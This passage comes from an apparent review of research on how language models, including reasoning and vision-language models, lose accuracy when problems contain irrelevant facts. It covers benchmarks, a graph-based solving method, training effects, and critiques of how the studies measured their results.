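In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on eight models from four families. They split 620 science problems into 3 to 13 turns each and added false premises, conflicting evidence or bad advice about method. Errors often stayed hidden for several turns before affecting later work. Some models that scored higher without these additions lost more accuracy with them, though they also had more to lose. Because the additions are misleading or false, the test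 measures gullibility more than distractibility.

### Bangla problems and executable graphs

In January 2026, Al Nazi and colleagues found much larger losses on their Bangla word problems. Two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, lost 14.2 to 19.9 points. They also wrote about five times as much text as the standard models, and nearly twice as much with distractors as without. Their output was limited to 7,168 tokens, so some of the losses may come from answers that were cut off.

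The team's alternative, †DAGGER, has the model write a graph instead of a chain of reasoning. Each quantity is a node, and the model marks the ones it considers irrelevant. For the bakery problem, the graph might be:

- trays = 12
- rolls per tray = 6
- blue trays = 5 (distractor)
- sold = 40
- baked = trays × rolls per tray
- left = baked − sold

A program starts at "left" and works backwards through whatever "left" depends on. It never reaches the blue trays, so they can't affect the answer. But the program doesn't check the dependencies themselves, so if the model makes "left" depend on the blue trays, the program will calculate the wrong answer without reporting an error.

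The table shows accuracy without and with distractors on the Bangla versions of two sets of school problems.

| Model and method | MGSM (%) | Loss | MSVAMP (%) | Loss | Average tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning | 88.0 → 70.5 | 17.5 | 81.1 → 66.9 | 14.2 | 3,128 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ordinary steps | 76.8 → 54.3 | 22.5 | 72.3 → 48.7 | 23.6 | 599 |
| Gemma 3 12B, graph, untrained | 60.4 → 47.7 | 12.7 | 74.2 → 61.1 | 13.1 | 316 |
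| Gemma 3 12B, graph, SFT | 70.0 → 56.8 | 13.2 | 76.8 → 65.4 | 11.4 | 334 |
| Gemma 3 12B, graph, SFT then GRPO | 78.4 → 64.0 | 14.4 | 78.8 → 66.8 | 12.0 | 359 |

The fully trained Gemma model used 89% fewer tokens than Qwen3-8B and lost slightly less accuracy when distractors were added. Qwen3-8B still scored higher with distractors on MGSM and about the same on MSVAMP. The claim that Gemma is more robust therefore depends partly on its lower starting score.

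Prompting Gemma to write graphs cut the average loss caused by distractors from about 23 points to 13. The loss was still 13 after both stages of training, which made the model better at the problems in general but no less distractible. The training problems contained an average of 0.21 distractors each, compared with 2.7 in the test.

Marking the distractors in the graphs also helped. After SFT on unmarked graphs, the 12B model scored 60.4% on MSVAMP with distractors, 5 points lower than after SFT on marked graphs. But the format needs a capable model. The 4B version solved only 31.4% of the MGSM problems with distractors, even after GRPO.

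GPT-4.1 gained less. On problems with distractors, prompting it for a graph raised its accuracy by 4.3 points on MGSM and 2.0 on MSVAMP compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting. Asking it for a Python-style program lowered its accuracy on both, so having a computer do the arithmetic isn't enough.

### Distractors in pictures

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, from June 2026, tests distractors placed in images. Its benchmark, Distract-Bench, has 506 questions about pictures. An image generator edited each picture to include something true but irrelevant to the question, and people checked that the answer hadn't changed.

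GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.1%, a loss of about 18 questions. Among open models, reasoning versions lost more than the models they came from in all six comparisons. Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points and its five reasoning versions lost 8.1 to 12.8, while Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 and its thinking version lost 4.0. Blur, noise and similar damage to the image affected base and reasoning versions about equally, so general fragility doesn't explain the reasoning versions' larger losses.

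Wrong answers mentioned the distractor far more often than right ones, at 53.4% against 9.1% for GPT-5 and 67.7% against 32.2% for the thinking version of Qwen3-VL. The distractor surely caused some of these errors. GPT-5 would probably still have got many of these questions wrong without it, since nearly 60 of its wrong answers mentioned the distractor but its score fell by only 18 questions. A model that is stuck may simply describe more of the picture, including the distractor.

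### The sentence about cats

The best-known distractor for reasoning models is probably the sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives". In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) appended it to maths problems, along with a reminder to save 20% of one's earnings and a question of the form "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They report that the three sentences together raised DeepSeek-R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%.

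That comparison is shaky because the combined figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. If the sentences were harmless and the model had an independent 1.5% chance of an error with each, it would make at least one error on 4.4% of problems. The same calculation for a smaller model trained on R1's outputs gives 8.2%, close to the reported 8.0%. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so the sentences may still have raised the error rate, but by much less than a factor of three.

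The results for single sentences are more informative. On R1, the reminder multiplied errors by 1.7 and the suggested answer doubled them. The cat sentence had no effect (1.0), although the abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. With 225 problems and an error rate of 1.5%, even a doubling means only three or four more wrong answers.

Rajeev and colleagues also found that 28% of R1's responses to altered problems were more than 1.5 times as long as its responses to the original problems. Part of this is chance, because response lengths vary between attempts. Nobody seems to have published the same test on current models. The nearest later result is GPT-5.5's small average change with made-up words, which are at least as irrelevant as the text about cats.

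### Whether longer reasoning lets distractors in

One explanation for the remaining sensitivity is that a longer chain of reasoning gives distractors, like other errors, more chances to enter. This assumes that the model doesn't discard the distractor at a later step.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested the idea on questions that needed almost no reasoning. Each question described two objects, such as an apple and an orange, included up to five irrelevant probability statements or snippets of Python code, and asked for a count of the objects. The answer was always 2. In one set-up, the prompt gave the model a budget for its reasoning. In the other, the prompt set no budget, and the team sorted five answers to each question by length.

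With the probability statements, Claude Opus 4's accuracy was almost perfect when it reasoned briefly and fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length, whether the team set its reasoning budget or let it choose the length. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but only when it chose the length itself. OpenAI's o3 held steady when the team set the budget and declined slightly when it chose the length itself.

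A reader on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, pointed out that sorting answers by length doesn't account for a model getting stuck on a particular attempt, when confusion could make the answer both long and wrong. The same objection applies to the finding in *Lost in the Noise* that longer answers tended to be less accurate when hard negatives were present. This explanation fits R1, whose accuracy didn't fall when the team controlled the reasoning budget. It fits Claude less well, because Claude's accuracy fell even when the budget was set from outside. However, telling a model to "ultrathink" about an apple and an orange may itself suggest that the question has a catch.

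In other tests, reasoning helped or did no harm. In *QMFOL*, GPT-5.4 lost 13.4 points with reasoning off and 1.7 with it on, while DeepSeek-V3.2's loss fell from 21.5 points to 2.6. Gema and colleagues found no decline in accuracy with longer reasoning on GSM-IC, the school math problems with one irrelevant sentence. When Zhang and colleagues added made-up words, a low level of reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more stable, but going from medium to high did not improve its results on the worst-affected questions.

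The difference probably lies in how much work the question needs. A model can use extra reasoning to work through a hard logic problem, but on a question about two pieces of fruit it has only the distractors left to think about. Extra reasoning also fixes some kinds of error better than others. At high effort, GPT-5.4 had almost stopped making calculation errors with the made-up words, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Subtracting the blue trays is much closer to those mistakes than to a calculation error.

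The Distract-Bench results still fit this account poorly, because the reasoning version lost more performance than its base model in every pair. The reasoning versions differ from their base models in both training and answer length, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible.

### The habit of using every fact

School problems usually contain only the facts they need, so models may learn to treat every number as relevant. Gema and colleagues saw this in models' reasoning on their counting task. The models tried to use everything in the prompt and returned to the distractors after considering the simple answer.

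Another of their tests suggests that models also choose a method based on how a question looks. The team wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles, such as one that gives the chance of a shared birthday among the people in a room and then asks how many rooms there are. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy on these questions when the team set the reasoning budget, most clearly for o3, probably because the distractors hid the resemblance to the puzzle.

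Yang and colleagues provide the best causal evidence. Their one-billion-parameter solver became far less distractible when they added distractors to its training problems, which was the only planned change. Most of its earlier sensitivity to distractors must therefore have come from the content of its training problems. It is less certain whether this holds for a large model trained on far more varied text.

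Information in the prompt can override habits of this kind. When Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from their lifestyles, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress as its reasoning got longer. Adding eight or sixteen worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this. In the GSM-NoOp study, however, worked examples did not help the two models discussed, even though the examples themselves contained an irrelevant clause.

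This explanation doesn't cover everything. Made-up words contain no facts to use, and they still changed some answers.

### Narrow training

A related explanation is that distractor training helps only against the kinds of distractor it includes. The Seirênes results fit this, since that training helped against misleading context but not against the plain irrelevant facts in GSMIR, though there was little room for improvement there. Yang and colleagues report that training with strong distractors also helps outside the training distribution, but they tested this on longer problems with distractors from the same generator, so the result doesn't contradict the explanation.

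†DAGGER is a better counterexample. Its graph format nearly halved the accuracy Gemma lost to distractors before any fine-tuning, so some protection doesn't depend on training with the right distractors. The protection was uneven, though, and numbers belonging to somebody else remained the hardest kind of distractor for every type of model that Al Nazi and colleagues tested. Training on one of their three kinds and testing on the other two would be a fairly easy way to settle whether training has to cover the right distractors.

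### What a final-answer reward misses

Reinforcement learning with a final-answer reward gives the same reward to a solver that ignored the distractor and one that used it but got the right answer by luck. Such lucky answers were common in the modulo-5 problems.

In ordinary arithmetic, training should rarely reward distraction, because a solver that subtracts an irrelevant quantity gets the wrong answer and no reward. The more serious problem is that most training questions contain no irrelevant quantities, so the reward can't penalise the mistake on them. The †DAGGER results fit this explanation. In all four comparisons, GRPO training on questions without added distractors raised accuracy more on clean questions than on questions with distractors. For the 4B model on MSVAMP, accuracy rose 5.3 points on clean questions and 0.5 points on those with distractors.

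When training prompts contained distractors, as in *Lost in the Noise*, rewarding only the answer improved all three models' performance against hard negatives. This is evidence against the explanation that the reward itself makes models distractible.

Final-answer rewards also can't explain sensitivity that appears before training uses them. Zhang and colleagues followed Ai2's OLMo 3 7B through its training and found that SFT made its answers much less stable when the researchers added made-up words, and DPO then reduced stability further. The finished versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B were also less stable than their base models. So benchmark scores can improve during post-training while stability gets worse, with or without a reward for the final answer.

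### When the prompt doesn't settle what is relevant

Sometimes a model can't determine which facts matter, either because the prompt doesn't include that information or because the model must first work out most of the solution.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case of the first kind. The model had to find a code in a long text. Up to 100 decoys with a different label, such as "backup code", did not lower its accuracy. But when a decoy repeated the code's sentence and changed only the number, a single one among 50 distractors cut accuracy from 100% to 67%, and two cut it to 33%.

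Those numbers are close to chance, which is 50% with one decoy and 33% with two, and each setting had only 15 trials. Nothing seems to have distinguished the right sentence from the decoys, so any reader would have had to guess. It would be unfair to call this distractibility. The doubtful clauses about small kiwis in GSM-NoOp have a milder version of the same fault.

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and varied how closely the distractors resembled the target problem. Close resemblance hurt performance in maths, where the distractor suggested a different operation, and hurt it most in analogies, where the distractor suggested a different rule. Resemblance made no difference when the question named the people or things to follow, because the names showed which facts belonged together.

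Mixing up the order of sentences across problems, without removing any, lowered average maths accuracy from 89.5% to 55.1%, a larger drop than resemblance would lead one to expect. The relevant and irrelevant facts were the same as before, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in working out how the facts connect.

The *QMFOL* distractors should be hard for the same reason, because a rule may look useful until the solver has followed it to a dead end. Gemini 3.1 Pro still lost less than a point, so good reasoning can overcome the difficulty of delayed relevance. That difficulty also cannot explain failures on easy cases like the bakery problem, where colour is clearly irrelevant even before the problem is solved. Zhang and colleagues also had three models rate each question's ambiguity, and the ratings had almost no relation to which answers changed.

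### Ignoring facts that matter

A model that learns to ignore distractors may also ignore facts it needs. Suppose the bakery problem said "five of the trays are empty" instead of "five of the trays are blue". Only seven trays would hold rolls, so the right answer would be (12 − 5) × 6 − 40 = 2. A model that has learned to skip any sentence beginning "five of the trays" would still answer 32.

Clean accuracy held up well after distractor training in both the Amazon study and GSM-DC. In the †DAGGER ablation, teaching models to mark quantities as irrelevant raised clean accuracy on MSVAMP by 0.1 and 0.6 points, so the models weren't discarding needed numbers to any noticeable extent. One of the reward experiments did lead to overcorrection, because a penalty for copying irrelevant text, used alone, discouraged the solver from using the prompt at all.

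But a clean problem is an easy test of this, since few of its facts look like distractors. *DERELAB* (2026) comes closest to measuring it properly, by giving a model new information turn by turn, some of it relevant and some not. On the easier problems, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36.2% of the irrelevant updates, compared with 0.9% for GPT-5.1 and 0.2% for Qwen3-32B.

A model that never changed its mind would score a perfect zero on that measure, so *DERELAB* also compares how far a model's confidence moves after relevant and irrelevant updates. GPT-5.1's confidence moved about 1.3 times as far for relevant updates as for irrelevant ones, so it can distinguish them, but irrelevant information still affected it considerably. For Llama 3.1 8B the ratio was 0.68 on the easier problems, so irrelevant updates had the larger effect.

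These comparisons are between different models, so none of them shows what distractor training does to a single model. To show that, a study would have to test the same solver on matched pairs, such as the blue and empty trays, before and after that training, and give credit only when it gets both problems in a pair right. A solver that always or never subtracts the five trays would then fail every pair. No study of distractor training seems to have run this test.
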